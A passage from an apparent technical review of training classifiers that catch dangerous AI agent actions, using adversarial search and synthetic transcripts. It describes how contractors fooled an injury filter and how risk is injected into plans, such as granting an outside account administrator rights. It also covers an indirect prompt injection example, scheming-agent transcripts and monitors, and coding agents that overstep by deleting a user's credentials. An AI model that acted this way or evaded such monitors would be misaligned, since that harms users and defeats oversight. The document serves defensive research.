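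The team trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, about 10% of which contained an injury. They set the threshold so low that the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, after finding that this hardly affected story quality. At that setting, an estimated one in 33,000 accepted continuations contained an injury, so random testing already rarely found a failure.

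Three rounds of search followed. First, contractors wrote excerpts that contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 0.05. Next, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these excerpts, and the team kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. In the last round, contractors edited excerpts that contained an injury, using a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, people labelled the new excerpts and the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far, removing as many ordinary excerpts as it added. The rounds supplied 18,910 training excerpts, but the labellers found an injury in only about a third of them. They found one in only 21% of the paraphrases, so paraphrasing often removed the injury.

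| | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a miss without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a miss with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Misses among 2,447 ordinary injuries | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless ordinary cases flagged | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Retraining about doubled the time a contractor needed to fool the classifier, with or without the tool. The final classifier also caught most of the cases that had fooled earlier versions, and most of the cases that still fooled it would have fooled those versions too, so retraining seems to have removed old weaknesses without creating many new ones. Still, 26 minutes is a small obstacle to anyone who wants to get past the filter.

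For ordinary inputs, the table shows no harm and no measurable benefit. The test could hardly have shown a benefit, because two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%. A classifier that misses injuries half as often could easily have missed two as well.

Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), soon concluded in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen well short of its aim, which was a classifier with no failures that the team could find. He also concluded that its first announcement had been too positive. The retraining had not reduced the random failure rate or removed the worst failures. Using the tool, a team member took about 40 minutes to produce a continuation that the final classifier scored as safe even though it contained an explicit, gruesome death.

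The follow-up analysis also suggests that the classifier had barely learned from the searched cases. At a threshold of 0.5, it rated more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted excerpts as harmless, although most contained an injury. Its resistance came from the very low threshold, at which a small rise in the score is enough to reject an excerpt. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to give higher scores to text with signs of the contractors' editing. He also thought that the model, with 304 million parameters, was too small to learn much from about 6,000 injurious examples. He therefore did not regard the project as proof that the approach fails, and larger models might do considerably better.

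### What the search can reach

An adversarial search can find only failures that result from what it varies. Uesato and colleagues vary the humanoid's starting pose, so their search cannot find falls caused by a broken sensor. CARS controls one vehicle at a time and no pedestrians or cyclists, so it cannot find crashes that two other vehicles must cause together.

Even among the failures it can reach, a search may return the same kind repeatedly. Adaptive stress testing is prone to this by design, because it looks for the single most likely failure and, after finding one, tries only to make it likelier. It also treats all failures as equally severe. Ziegler's contractors had a similar incentive. They were told to get the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly produced borderline cases, such as injuries the text only implied. Many reused a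 few simple tricks, which kept working because the team updated the classifier only once during the last round. Researchers on the team searched in other ways and found more blatant injuries with the same tool.

Automating the search did not solve this problem. Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model to write excerpts on which two classifiers disagreed, hoping that one of them had missed an injury. Often one classifier had raised a false alarm instead, and the excerpts were too similar to one another.

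Uesato and colleagues argue that their failure estimates show good coverage. If the search had badly neglected some kind of failure, the rare failures of that kind would have had very large weights, and the estimates would have varied widely. The track example shows a gap in this argument. If the search spends only 1% of its 2,000 runs on gentle tracks, then in 98% of attempts it will see no crash there and will estimate a failure rate of about 0.2%. This is within a factor of three of the true 0.3%, so the method would pass the test at the 95% level while missing a third of all crashes. Uesato and colleagues also report better results than random testing under stricter tolerances, which weakens this objection but does not remove it for rare kinds of failure.

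Some design choices push a search towards neglected conditions. The humanoid's predictor compares each pose with similar ones from training, and if there are none, its score moves towards one half. That is extremely high for an agent that falls so rarely, so the search tries unfamiliar poses early. Uesato and colleagues also suggest running random tests alongside the search and relying on the random tests whenever they find several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. For searches by people, Ziegler recommends rewarding the most blatant misses and retraining after every small batch, so that a trick stops working soon after someone discovers it.

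## How do language models write unsafe agent transcripts?

Many agents work entirely through text, so a language model can imitate their transcripts. Developers can ask a model to write a dangerous transcript instead of waiting for an agent to fail or searching for conditions that make it fail. They can also run a real agent with simulated tools or on a harmful task. The four common methods differ in how much of the transcript a model invents and in where the label comes from.

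| Route | The agent's actions | The tools' replies | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes the whole transcript | Invented | Invented | A plan that fixes the outcome before the writing starts |
| A model injects risk into a harmless trajectory | Invented, then altered | Invented or left out | The injection itself |
| An agent acts while a model imitates the tools | Chosen by the agent | Invented | A judge, usually another model, that reads the run afterwards |
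| An agent that tends to comply with harmful requests runs with tools | Chosen by the agent | Produced by the tools | The type of task and the tools the agent called |

Two earlier projects used parts of this approach. ToolEmu (2023) had a language model imitate tools so researchers could test agents without connecting them to real software. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025) were trained on chat messages that language models wrote to fit a list of permitted and forbidden content.

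### Injecting risk into a harmless plan

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025) built AuraGen to train a classifier that reads an agent's plan before the agent acts on it (*Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*). Each AuraGen trajectory is therefore a list of intended actions, without tool replies.

A language model starts from a description of a setting, the tools available there and any constraints on the task. It writes a user's request and a harmless plan that fulfils it:

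T = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Each *a* is one tool call. The team based the settings on websites that list tools for agents and on app descriptions from OpenAI's GPT Store. They had to reconstruct the GPT Store apps' tools by hand.

AuraGen then draws one of eight risk categories: privacy violations, financial loss, misinformation, loss of availability, unauthorized actions, outside attacks, discrimination, and lack of accountability. Users can choose each category's probability for a given setting or let a language model estimate it. AuraGen also draws one of four injection strategies, and a model rewrites the plan to match the category and strategy.

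- **Single-step perturbation** turns one action, aᵢ, into a harmful one.
- **Multi-step corruption** replaces a run of consecutive actions, aᵢ to aⱼ, with a harmful sequence and leaves the rest alone.
- **New branch diversion** keeps the first k actions, then abandons the task for a harmful ending.
- **Bridged branch diversion** keeps the first k actions and the last one, aₙ, and puts harmful actions in between.

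Suppose a user asks a coding agent to clean up old code branches. A branch is a separate line of work on a program, which a programmer merges into the main version when it is ready. Deleting a merged branch loses nothing, but deleting an unmerged one can destroy the only copy of someone's work. The harmless plan has five steps:

1. List the project's branches.
2. Find those already merged into the main version.
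3. Select those that nobody has changed for three months.
4. Delete the selected branches.
5. Send the user a list of what was deleted.

If AuraGen draws the category "unauthorized actions", the four strategies could produce the plans below, with the new actions in bold. (In the names of the strategies, "branch" means a path the plan takes, not a branch of code.)

| Strategy | Plan after injection |
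|---|---|
| Single-step perturbation | Steps 1 to 3; **delete every branch except the main one**; step 5 |
| Multi-step corruption | Step 1; **remove the lock that protects the release branches**; **select every branch that nobody has changed for three months, including release branches**; steps 4 and 5 |
| New branch diversion | Steps 1 and 2; **create a new access key for the project**; **make an outside account an administrator** |
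| Bridged branch diversion | Steps 1 and 2; **make an outside account an administrator**; **delete the old merged branches**; step 5 |

A classifier can catch the single-step version by looking at one action. In the multi-step version, step 4 has the same wording as before but now deletes versions of the program that customers may be using, so the danger depends on the earlier steps. The new-branch version abandons the task. The bridged version does the task and ends with the report the user expected, so checking only the outcome would reveal nothing wrong. The definitions overlap somewhat, because a multi-step corruption that stops just before the last action has the same form as a bridged diversion.

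Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 training samples this way, and each strategy accounts for about a quarter of the injections. The plans average 15 actions, though half have nine or fewer.

### Scoring the injected plans

A rewritten plan can be incoherent, or not dangerous at all. AuraGen therefore has a small language model score each one from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

- **Causal consistency.** The injected actions fit logically into the sequence.
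- **Postcondition continuity.** They leave the system in a state from which the next original action is still possible. If an injected step closed the user's account, for example, the agent could not send its report in step 5.
- **Rationality.** An attacker would gain clearly more from the injected actions than they cost.
- **Justification sufficiency.** A short explanation makes clear why the risk arises in this context.
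- **Risk matching.** The category is the best fit of the eight. If the bridged plan copied the code to an outside server instead of adding an administrator, "privacy violations" would fit better than "unauthorized actions", and the score should drop.

The rationality criterion suits attacks better than accidents. Nobody gains when an agent deletes every branch by mistake, so the single-step plan above might score badly even though it resembles the real failure in which an agent tried to delete the wrong job. Filtering by this score could remove the kind of mistake that a catastrophe classifier most needs in its training data.

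The scoring model was trained on scores that a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, gave to synthetic plans. The team compared DeepSeek-R1's scores with human scores in three groups of samples and found correlations from 0.46 to 0.88, with the lowest for causal consistency.

When Huang and colleagues kept only plans that scored above 2 on every criterion, the trained classifier became slightly worse at naming the risk category than with no filter. They then trained a simple second model to predict from the five scores whether a human reviewer would keep a plan, and filtering with this model improved the results modestly. However, the reviewers had made their decisions while building the same benchmark that the team used to measure the improvement, so the filter may partly have learned those reviewers' preferences.

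### Planning the failure before writing it

AuraGen's categories mix causes with consequences. For instance, an outside attack can lead to financial loss, but AuraGen assigns only one of the two labels. *AgentDoG* avoids this by drawing source, failure mode and harm separately. Its 8 sources, 14 failure modes and 10 harms give 1,120 possible combinations.

The pipeline also sets at the start whether the agent will handle the risk safely. It then selects candidate tools from a library of about 10,000, which the team assembled from public collections of tool descriptions. The benchmark R-Judge, by comparison, covers 114 tools.

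A planning model first works out a task in which the risk could arise naturally, then writes a structured plan that specifies the steps, the tools and the point where the risk enters. Separate generators follow the plan step by step to write the user's request, the agent's actions and the tools' replies. If the risk comes from a tool, the tool's reply at that point contains the malicious or false content.

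For the branch clean-up, the pipeline might draw "corrupted tool feedback", "failure to validate tool outputs" and "functional harm". The tool that looks for merged branches then returns a tampered list that includes an unmerged one. In an unsafe transcript, the agent deletes that branch, while in a safe one it checks the list against the project's history, notices the discrepancy and leaves the branch alone. Both transcripts contain the tampering, so the label depends on how the agent responds to it.

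Programs then remove transcripts with missing turns or unusable tool calls. Further rules and a language model check that the source, failure mode and harm in the text match the ones drawn for that transcript. After the risk appears, an unsafe transcript must also contain evidence that the agent went wrong. About 52% of the transcripts pass all the checks, and the data set contains more than 100,000.

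Drawing a scenario's attributes independently gives wide coverage but also produces some odd combinations, such as wasted computing time that causes psychological harm. A model can hardly write a convincing transcript for that, so it probably generates some text that the checks later discard.

The successor, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), keeps the three separate draws and adds categories for new kinds of agent. The categories for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, include destructive changes to a user's files and unsafe shell commands. Those for OpenClaw, an agent that keeps information between sessions, include bypassing a required approval. *AgentDoG 1.5* also cuts the training set to about 1,000 samples, selected by estimating how much each one influences the trained model.

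### Safe and unsafe endings from the same opening

*AgentDoG* plans each transcript separately, so a safe transcript and an unsafe one usually differ in the task, the tools and much else besides the agent's decision. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, write transcripts in groups to control for this. Their data generator, StepGen, starts with an unsafe transcript whose plan marks exactly one action as the first unsafe one. If a plan has no such action or more than one, StepGen discards it and asks for another. It then keeps everything before the marked action and writes two new endings:

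safe transcript = (unsafe transcript before step i*) + (new ending from step i* on)

Here i* is the number of the marked step. In one ending, the agent declines to continue, which usually ends the run. In the other, it recognizes the risk and completes the task safely. The group's fourth transcript shows a separate, harmless task that uses the same tools.

Suppose a project file contains a planted instruction to delete the backup branch too. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. All three matched transcripts begin with the agent listing the branches and reading the file. In the first, the agent then deletes the backup branch. In the second, it stops and explains why, and in the third, it deletes only the old merged branches. In the fourth transcript, a user asks the agent to delete a particular branch, and it does so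 with the same tool. A classifier that had only learned to flag the delete tool would wrongly flag this transcript.

Zheng and colleagues label each action as well as the whole transcript, which suits a blocker. AuraGen labels complete plans, and *AgentDoG* labels only whether any step in the run was unsafe.

The plan also records whether each value the agent passes to a tool came from the user, an earlier tool reply or the system. In the example, the name of the backup branch comes from a file, not from the user. A program can check where a value came from without deciding whether the action is dangerous, and the record gives the labelling model more concrete information.

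StepGen uses one language model, GLM-5.1, to write the plan, simulate the agent and most of the tools, label the actions and audit the result. To make the agent's reasoning more natural, StepGen hides the information about the risk while the model writes the agent's thoughts, and shows it the full plan only when it writes the action. It also uses a table to rule out incompatible combinations of source, failure mode and harm.

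Of 5,250 groups in a batch of prompt injections, 5,048 passed the mechanical checks. The auditing model then scored them on six criteria, including whether the marked action was the unsafe one and whether the tool replies were plausible. Only 1,630 groups, or 31% of the original 5,250, received the required score of at least 14 out of 18 with no zeros. Even with a detailed plan, the model often failed to write groups that another call to the same model would accept. The rejected groups did not necessarily have wrong labels, since a group could also fail for an implausible tool reply.

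### An agent in a simulated computer

*MirrorGuard* gives an agent a tempting task and lets it decide what to do, whereas in the systems described so far, the plan determines the agent's actions. To create a task, a language model starts with an application, such as a terminal or a web browser, and invents a user with a goal. It then sets security rules, for example against downloading untrusted programs, and writes an instruction that could lead the agent to break one. The risk must emerge over several ordinary-looking steps. *MirrorGuard* produced 1,288 of these task outlines.

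The agent then works in the text simulator, which keeps a record of the machine's open windows and files. After each action, a language model predicts the effect and updates the record, and a fixed program turns the active window into a description for the agent. If the agent deletes a file, the file disappears from the record, so it can't reappear later. A language model that generates each reply from the conversation alone may describe the deleted file as still there.

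The record guarantees only that the transcript is consistent. The language model still generates the result of each command, and if it wrongly shows a system asking for confirmation before deleting a branch, the record will preserve the mistake.

Before each action, the agent writes a short thought about what to do next. After the run, a second model judges whether each thought is secure, and its judgment becomes the label. In a manual check of 500 samples, the judge agreed with people about 99% of the time. This is strong evidence that it applies the team's rules as people would, but the check did not test what the actions would have done on a real machine.

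*MirrorGuard* uses the data to train a model that rewrites insecure thoughts. Another model writes a safer version of each insecure thought, perhaps one in which the agent checks a file's contents before deleting it. The final set has 14,849 insecure thoughts with corrections and 9,534 secure ones. Developers could instead use the secure and insecure labels, without the corrections, to train a catastrophe classifier.

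### Recording agents that do harm

Developers can also run an agent with tools and record what it does. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected tasks from four existing sets of harmful requests and attacks on agents. They used a language model to turn these into coherent multi-turn tasks, then had agents carry them out in tool environments. They built a training set from 5,288 trajectories.

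Each run's label comes from the type of task and the tools the agent called. A harmless run gets "proceed", and a run on a directly harmful request gets "refuse". If an attacker planted an instruction in an otherwise legitimate task and the agent followed it, the label is "update", because the agent should revise its plan but still do the user's work. A language model then writes a safety analysis and its own decision for each run, and the team discards runs where that decision contradicts the label.

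Tool calls are good evidence when developers planted the harmful goal and know which calls would achieve it. They are less useful for accidents. An agent calls the same tool whether it deletes the right branch or the wrong one, so a labeller has to know which branch the user meant.

The route also depends on agents that follow harmful instructions, since a refusal provides no dangerous action to record. When Sun and colleagues tested unprotected agents on instructions planted in tool replies, the attack succeeded in 99% of cases with Qwen3-32B and 27% with GPT-5.1. A developer would therefore need more than three times as many runs with GPT-5.1 to collect the same number of failures. However, failures from Qwen3-32B may be less representative if the classifier is meant to monitor an agent that usually resists and fails only in subtler ways.

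### Comparing the routes

Unsafe transcripts are very cheap to write with a language model. Huang and colleagues put the cost of one AuraGen sample at under $0.02 with GPT-5 at its September 2025 prices, so 20,000 would cost less than $400. If only 31% of samples pass strict checks, each usable one costs about three times as much, which is still cheap. For a small test, the same team had two experts edit harmless plans by hand, which yielded only 100 harmful plans. Running an agent takes more computation than writing a transcript, and using real software also requires setting up and restoring its environment. *AgentDoG 1.5* reports that its simulated training environments need about a hundredth of the memory and start-up time of environments that run software in isolated containers.

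Written transcripts can cover any failure the developers think to list, including ones too destructive to try, but their variety depends on which transcripts pass the checks. Of the 10,815 records that StepGen kept, 63% involve indirect prompt injection and only 2% involve a malicious request from the user. None of the eight sources of risk in this set is an error arising purely from the agent's own reasoning, although *AgentDoG* has a category for such errors. Recordings of an agent actually doing tasks can include failures that nobody listed. Sun and colleagues make limited use of this advantage in their recorded runs, because their dangerous tasks all start from a harmful request or an attack.

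Huang and colleagues argue that model-written trajectories are realistic because real agents are also language models. This is a reasonable point about style, but a model writing a failure to order is told to make the agent fail, whereas a real agent usually fails while working on something else. *MirrorGuard* avoids this problem by leaving the decision to the agent, though the consequences are still imaginary. In recorded runs, both the decisions and the consequences can be realistic if the tools behave like the ones in actual use. These failures are still synthetic because the developers chose the harmful goal.

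The reliability of the labels is harder to compare, because only some of the teams checked them against human judgement. A label set by a plan before the transcript is written can be wrong if the transcript doesn't follow the plan. Similarly, many of the paraphrases in Ziegler and colleagues' project no longer contained an injury. The best evidence comes from a separate test set of 500 transcripts produced by *AgentDoG*'s pipeline. Four models from different developers judged whether each transcript was safe, and they disagreed on 227 of them. People then reviewed all the disputed transcripts. They also checked a fifth of the undisputed ones and confirmed every label in that sample.

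Some of the disagreement surely reflects errors by the judges rather than ambiguous transcripts. But the much larger training set comes from the same kind of pipeline and went through only automatic checks, so careful reviewers might dispute a noticeable share of its labels. Recorded tool calls avoid part of this problem because they show what the agent did, and they are probably the most reliable basis for labels on planted tasks.

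## What can a classifier learn from synthetic failures besides danger?

A classifier learns whatever separates the dangerous examples in its training data from the harmless ones. With synthetic failures, that may be the danger itself, but it may also be transcript length, phrases the generator often uses, or tool replies that look too tidy. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it separates the classes in the training data but has nothing to do with danger. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can do very well on synthetic test cases and still miss nearly every real failure.

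### The gap between the two distributions

Transcripts x of real failures follow a distribution p_real(x | dangerous), and transcripts of synthetic failures follow another, p_syn(x | dangerous). Developers need a classifier that works on real failures but have to train it mostly on synthetic ones.

Some real failures have no synthetic counterpart, so p_syn is zero where p_real is positive. The importance weights that correct for an adversarial search don't help here, because there are no examples to weight. StepGen's data, for instance, contains no pure reasoning errors, so it has no direct counterpart to the agent that tried to delete the wrong job.

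Held-out synthetic data can't show how much worse a classifier does on real failures. Suppose the synthetic failures cover 80% of the real ones, and the classifier catches 95% of the covered kinds and 10% of the rest. It then catches 78% of real failures but 95% of the held-out synthetic ones.

### When every dangerous example is synthetic

Real logs of harmless runs are plentiful, so a developer may combine them with synthetic failures. The source of a transcript then predicts its label perfectly, and the classifier can learn to detect synthetic text instead of danger.

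Suppose the generator leaves a stylistic mark, such as a particular way of ending tool replies, in 95% of its failures. The same mark occurs by chance in 1% of all real logs, dangerous or harmless. A classifier that simply flags every transcript with the mark gets these results:

| | Held-out test (synthetic failures, real harmless logs) | Actual use (real failures, real harmless logs) |
|---|---|---|
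| Dangerous cases caught | 95% | 1% |
| Harmless cases flagged | 1% | 1% |
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.50 |

In actual use this classifier is no better than chance, and nothing in the held-out test hints at a problem.

A classifier that also considers what the agent does is still affected. If it trains on equal numbers of synthetic failures and real harmless logs, its ideal output f(x) satisfies

f(x) / (1 − f(x)) = p_syn(x | dangerous) / p_real(x | harmless)

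If style and events are independent within each source, the right-hand side is the product of an events ratio and a style ratio. The style ratio is 0.95/0.01 = 95 for a transcript with the mark and 0.05/0.99, or about 1/20, for one without. Since 99% of real failures lack the mark, f exceeds 0.5 for them only if their events are more than about 20 times as common in synthetic failures as in harmless logs. That may be true of blatant failures, but it probably isn't true of subtle ones.

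If the same generator also writes the harmless examples, the mark appears in about 95% of both classes. The style ratio is then 1, so the mark carries no information about the class.

### Marks left by editing

Even when one generator produces both classes, they can differ in ways unrelated to danger if only the dangerous class goes through an extra step, as in AuraGen's risk injection. For example, if the edited step deletes a whole project and the next step still lists the project's branches, the plan no longer makes sense. A real agent would have received an error message and done something else. A classifier trained on such plans can learn to flag incoherence instead of danger.

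There is only indirect evidence on how often this happens. Safiron, the classifier that Huang and colleagues trained on AuraGen's plans, correctly sorted 95% of the plans in their own benchmark. Three reviewers had to approve every plan there as coherent, so Safiron can't have reached this accuracy by spotting grossly incoherent plans. But the dangerous plans were made with the same four injection strategies as the training data, and may still contain subtler traces of the rewriting.

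Zheng and colleagues tested Safiron on two sets of agent transcripts from other teams. Its accuracy was 53.5% and 52.6%, little better than a coin toss, while a general language model with half as many parameters and no special training reached 70.0% and 84.6%. What Safiron learned from AuraGen's plans was of little use on these transcripts. The unfamiliar format may explain much of the drop, because Safiron was built for plans and the transcripts include dialogue and tool replies.

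Huang and colleagues also tested Safiron on plans that two experts had made harmful by hand. After a second model converted the plans to Safiron's usual format, Safiron classified more than 90% of them correctly. This rules out a shortcut based on the phrasing of the language model that injected the risks. However, the experts edited only the harmful plans, so Safiron could still have been detecting signs of editing.

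### Danger stated too openly

Language models tend to write villains who explain themselves. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* when they generated transcripts of scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own goal while appearing to cooperate. They used the transcripts to choose and refine prompts for a language model that scores how suspicious an agent's actions are.

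One of their two pipelines, STRIDE, has a model write the whole transcript at once. The prompt tells the model not to mention the hidden goal, even in the agent's private reasoning, and repeats the ban in capitals. The team removes the agent's reasoning from every transcript before scoring it. Even so, the cues cited in successful classifiers' explanations included code comments and names in which the agent referred to making its behaviour "subtle". An agent that deletes the wrong branch by mistake leaves no such cue, so a classifier that has learned to rely on one may miss the deletion.

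### How a scenario's wording can give away the label

Recorded runs of real agents can contain shortcuts too. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents exceed their authority on harmless requests. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. An agent that deletes the credentials finishes the tidying but causes serious damage.

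The team prepared 76 scenarios in two versions each, which differed only in whether they included a passage stating what the user had authorized. The table shows the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped when running on each of three language models.

| Language model | With the declaration | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

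Qu and colleagues conclude that an agent with a declaration matches its actions against the text instead of working out the limits for itself. That is plausible, but the rates alone don't establish it, because a declaration also gives the agent useful information, and an agent that follows clear instructions should overstep less.

The experiment tested agents, but a classifier trained on its runs could learn to detect a missing declaration instead of danger. For GLM-4.6, the 17.1% corresponds to 13 dangerous runs. Across all 152 runs, those 13 all lack the declaration, as do 63 of the 139 harmless ones. A classifier could therefore reach an AUROC of 0.77 by flagging every run without a declaration, regardless of what the agent did. In actual use, few users write out what they authorize, so the classifier would flag almost everything.

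Putting the declaration in every scenario removes this shortcut but also removes most of the failures. It may also train a classifier to compare actions with a list that real users rarely supply. Leaving it out of every scenario is closer to ordinary use, but then the labels depend on what the user would have wanted, which the developers have to decide for each scenario.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the scenarios. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand. In a set of 500, they varied four other features at the same time, such as the style of the prompt and the number of distracting files, and the effect for Claude Code with GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points. Results on the smaller set also varied between rounds. The rate for MiniMax-M2.7 without the declaration was 21.1% in one round and 6.6% in another.

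The software used to run the model can also reveal the label. In the larger set, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, a rival product that asks before continuing. If a developer pooled equal numbers of runs from both, about 96% of the failures would have Claude Code's log format. The format would then strongly predict danger in the pool, but it would not help distinguish dangerous Claude Code runs from harmless ones.

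### Too few kinds of failure

If all the dangerous examples involve planted instructions, a classifier can learn to recognize planted instructions. To test how much a narrow training set matters, Zheng and colleagues trained one classifier on two sources of risk, malicious user requests and planted instructions, and another on the same number of examples from all eight sources in their data.

| Training data | Accuracy on the two sources | Accuracy on the other six |
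|---|---|---|
| None (the original language model) | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Two sources | 76.3% | 74.9% |
| Eight sources | 82.2% | 76.8% |

Training on the narrow set lowered accuracy by only about two points on the six sources it left out, so the classifier had learned something more general than the two kinds of attack. More surprisingly, the broader set raised accuracy by six points on the two original sources, although it presumably contained fewer examples of them. This may be because variety makes shortcuts less reliable during training, so the classifier depends on them less.

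This is a mild test of unfamiliar failures. StepGen samples its tools and risks the same way as the benchmark, so the six new sources may have familiar styles and consequences. The result is therefore weak evidence about accidents in ordinary use.

### Wrong labels

Labelling errors do the most harm when they follow a pattern, because the classifier can learn the pattern. Qu and colleagues label runs with fixed rules about the agent's actions and the state of the files. When a person re-labelled 50 runs, the rules had flagged every run that the person considered overeager, but the person agreed with only 76% of the flags. All the false flags came from one of the 24 kinds of scenario, where an empty record of the files after the run triggered a faulty rule. A classifier trained on these labels would learn to flag that kind of scenario regardless of what the agent did.

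For nine other kinds, the rules never recorded a violation. Qu and colleagues attribute this to cases the rules miss, such as when an agent only talks about overstepping or its actions have effects the rules don't check. So although the rules caught every overeager run in a sample of 50, this is weak evidence that they miss little.

### Filters with the classifier's blind spots

A language model that filters generated transcripts does much the same job as the classifier. If both rely on the same features of the text, they will tend to miss the same cases.

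Suppose a generator writes 700 obvious failures and 300 subtle ones, and the filter recognizes 95% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. It keeps 665 obvious failures and 60 subtle ones, so the subtle share falls from 30% to 8%, and the classifier has few subtle failures to learn from. If the developers also filter the test set, a classifier that recognizes exactly the same cases as the filter will score 100% on it but would catch only 72.5% of the original failures.

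Storf and colleagues address this by giving the filter information that the classifier never receives. In STRIDE, the generator lists the messages that contain the misbehaviour and quotes from them. The filter gets this list and the scenario the generator was asked to write, then checks that the quoted actions exist and carry out the hidden task. Checking a known plan is much easier than discovering it, so subtle cases are more likely to pass the filter.

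Their other pipeline, Gloom, has one model play the agent and another simulate its tools. Gloom's filter receives a description of the behaviour the agent was told to show, with instructions to check whether that behaviour is actually present, even if well hidden. Both pipelines keep the hidden task out of the transcript that the classifier scores.

The reasoning behind this remedy is sound, but Storf and colleagues did not compare it with an ordinary filter. The remedy may also create a different kind of label error, because a model given the plan can mislabel ambiguous actions as harmful. In a published STRIDE example, an agent evaluates two models on a safety test and finds 58 duplicates among its 1,250 entries. It keeps whichever copy has the easier difficulty rating and tells the user. The transcript counts as scheming because the generator was asked for an agent that manipulates safety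 research. But the duplicates contain the same question, and an honest but careless agent could have done the same thing. A classifier can learn little from these actions alone except to treat removing duplicates as suspicious.

### Evidence for the other remedies

Matched safe and unsafe examples have the best support. Adding StepGen's harmless transcripts with the same tools raised the classifier's F1 on a set of individual agent actions from 69.2 to 75.2, with the number of training examples held constant. (F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if the classifier catches most dangerous cases and most of its flags are correct.)

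StepGen also matches safe and unsafe endings that follow the same opening, but Zheng and colleagues did not test this kind of matching separately. It should keep a classifier from using the task or the early steps as shortcuts, since both versions share them. Newly written endings can also fit the changed action better than steps left over from the original. But only the safe endings are added later, so a classifier could learn to treat an abrupt change of style at the branching point as a sign of safety.

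Despite the matching, the classifier was biased towards flagging. After its first stage of training on this data, it called about 31% of harmless cases unsafe and missed 9% of the dangerous ones. A further stage that gave more weight to whichever class had the lower accuracy reduced the false alarms to about 22% but raised the misses to 14%.

Each of Qu and colleagues' scenarios can supply matched examples, with and without violations, from executed runs. Before admitting a scenario, the team runs a cautious, a moderate and an overeager script through it. The cautious script must commit fewer violations than the overeager one, and it must be possible to finish the task without any violation. The team uses this check to build a test for agents and has not trained a classifier on the results.

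STRIDE and Gloom both generate harmless transcripts as well as scheming ones. Gloom's harmless agents are sometimes clumsy or make accidental errors, so the classifier has to learn to separate accidents from deceit. That distinction is useful for detecting scheming, but a catastrophe classifier trained on the same labels could learn to label disastrous accidents as harmless.

Instructions chosen on these transcripts also worked on agents running real software, so the data contains a usable signal. When Storf and colleagues refined their best instructions further, however, scores on executed runs stopped improving or fell, and they suspected that the changes exploited quirks of the synthetic data. One set of instructions from an automatic optimizer supports this. It includes warnings about agents that schedule changes during holidays or claim that their decisions will last "across system updates".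 These behaviors look more like recurring plots in generated stories than general signs of scheming. But quirks are probably not the whole explanation, since instructions tuned on 1,000 runs from the test environments did no better.

Using several models to generate the data should make any one model's habits less useful to a classifier. Huang and colleagues built their benchmark with eight models from five developers, and often had one model write the harmless plan and another add the risk, but they did not measure the effect of mixing models. Mixing can also introduce a shortcut, because dangerous plans may contain a second writing style that harmless plans lack. A simple fix is to have the second model rewrite some harmless plans without adding a risk. Each generator must also contribute to both classes. The median STRIDE transcript has about 4,500 tokens (words or parts of words) and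 the median Gloom transcript about 21,800, so if each supplied one class, a classifier could largely separate the classes by length alone.

No separate test validates the realism checks either. STRIDE uses a second model to assess whether each transcript looks real, and sends its feedback to the generator until the transcript passes, usually within three or four attempts. At first, the second model flagged the misbehaviour itself as a problem, so the generator removed it. Storf and colleagues fixed this by instructing both models to leave the misbehaviour out of the realism assessment. Without the fix, the check would have produced harmless transcripts labelled as dangerous.

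### Testing for shortcuts

The simplest test is to train a model to tell synthetic transcripts from real ones. Both sets should be harmless, since otherwise the model could separate them by detecting danger. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that there are few differences a similar classifier could learn. An AUROC near 1 shows that such differences exist, but not that the catastrophe classifier uses them. To find out, developers can check whether the real harmless transcripts that the model rates as most likely synthetic also get the highest danger scores from the classifier. STRIDE's realism check is a weaker version of this test, because a language model that reads one transcript at a time may miss statistical differences that a trained model would find.

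Developers can also have the generator rewrite real harmless logs in its own style without adding danger. If the danger scores rise, the classifier is reacting to style. In the example with the stylistic mark, the share of harmless logs flagged would rise from 1% to about 95%. This test needs no real failures, but someone has to check that the rewriting didn't change the events.

Developers can test how much a scenario gives away by training a classifier on the user's request alone, without the agent's actions. In the 152 pooled Claude Code runs, such a classifier could reach 0.77 from the missing declaration. A high score can be acceptable, because a malicious request is a legitimate warning sign. For harmless requests, however, most of the evidence should come from the agent's actions.

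Finally, developers can hold back one generator or one kind of failure and use it only for testing. A large drop in performance indicates that the classifier depended on something specific to its training sources. A small drop is less informative, because different language models produce text with many of the same features, and a classifier that relies on those features will still pass. Detecting that reliance requires testing on real failures.

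## Do classifiers trained in simulation hold up in new environments, on real machines and against a learning agent?

A good score on held-out runs from the same simulator shows little about how a classifier will perform elsewhere. Researchers have tried harder tests, but most of these measure the whole system's performance, so they often leave out the classifier's own error rates.

### New layouts and new levels

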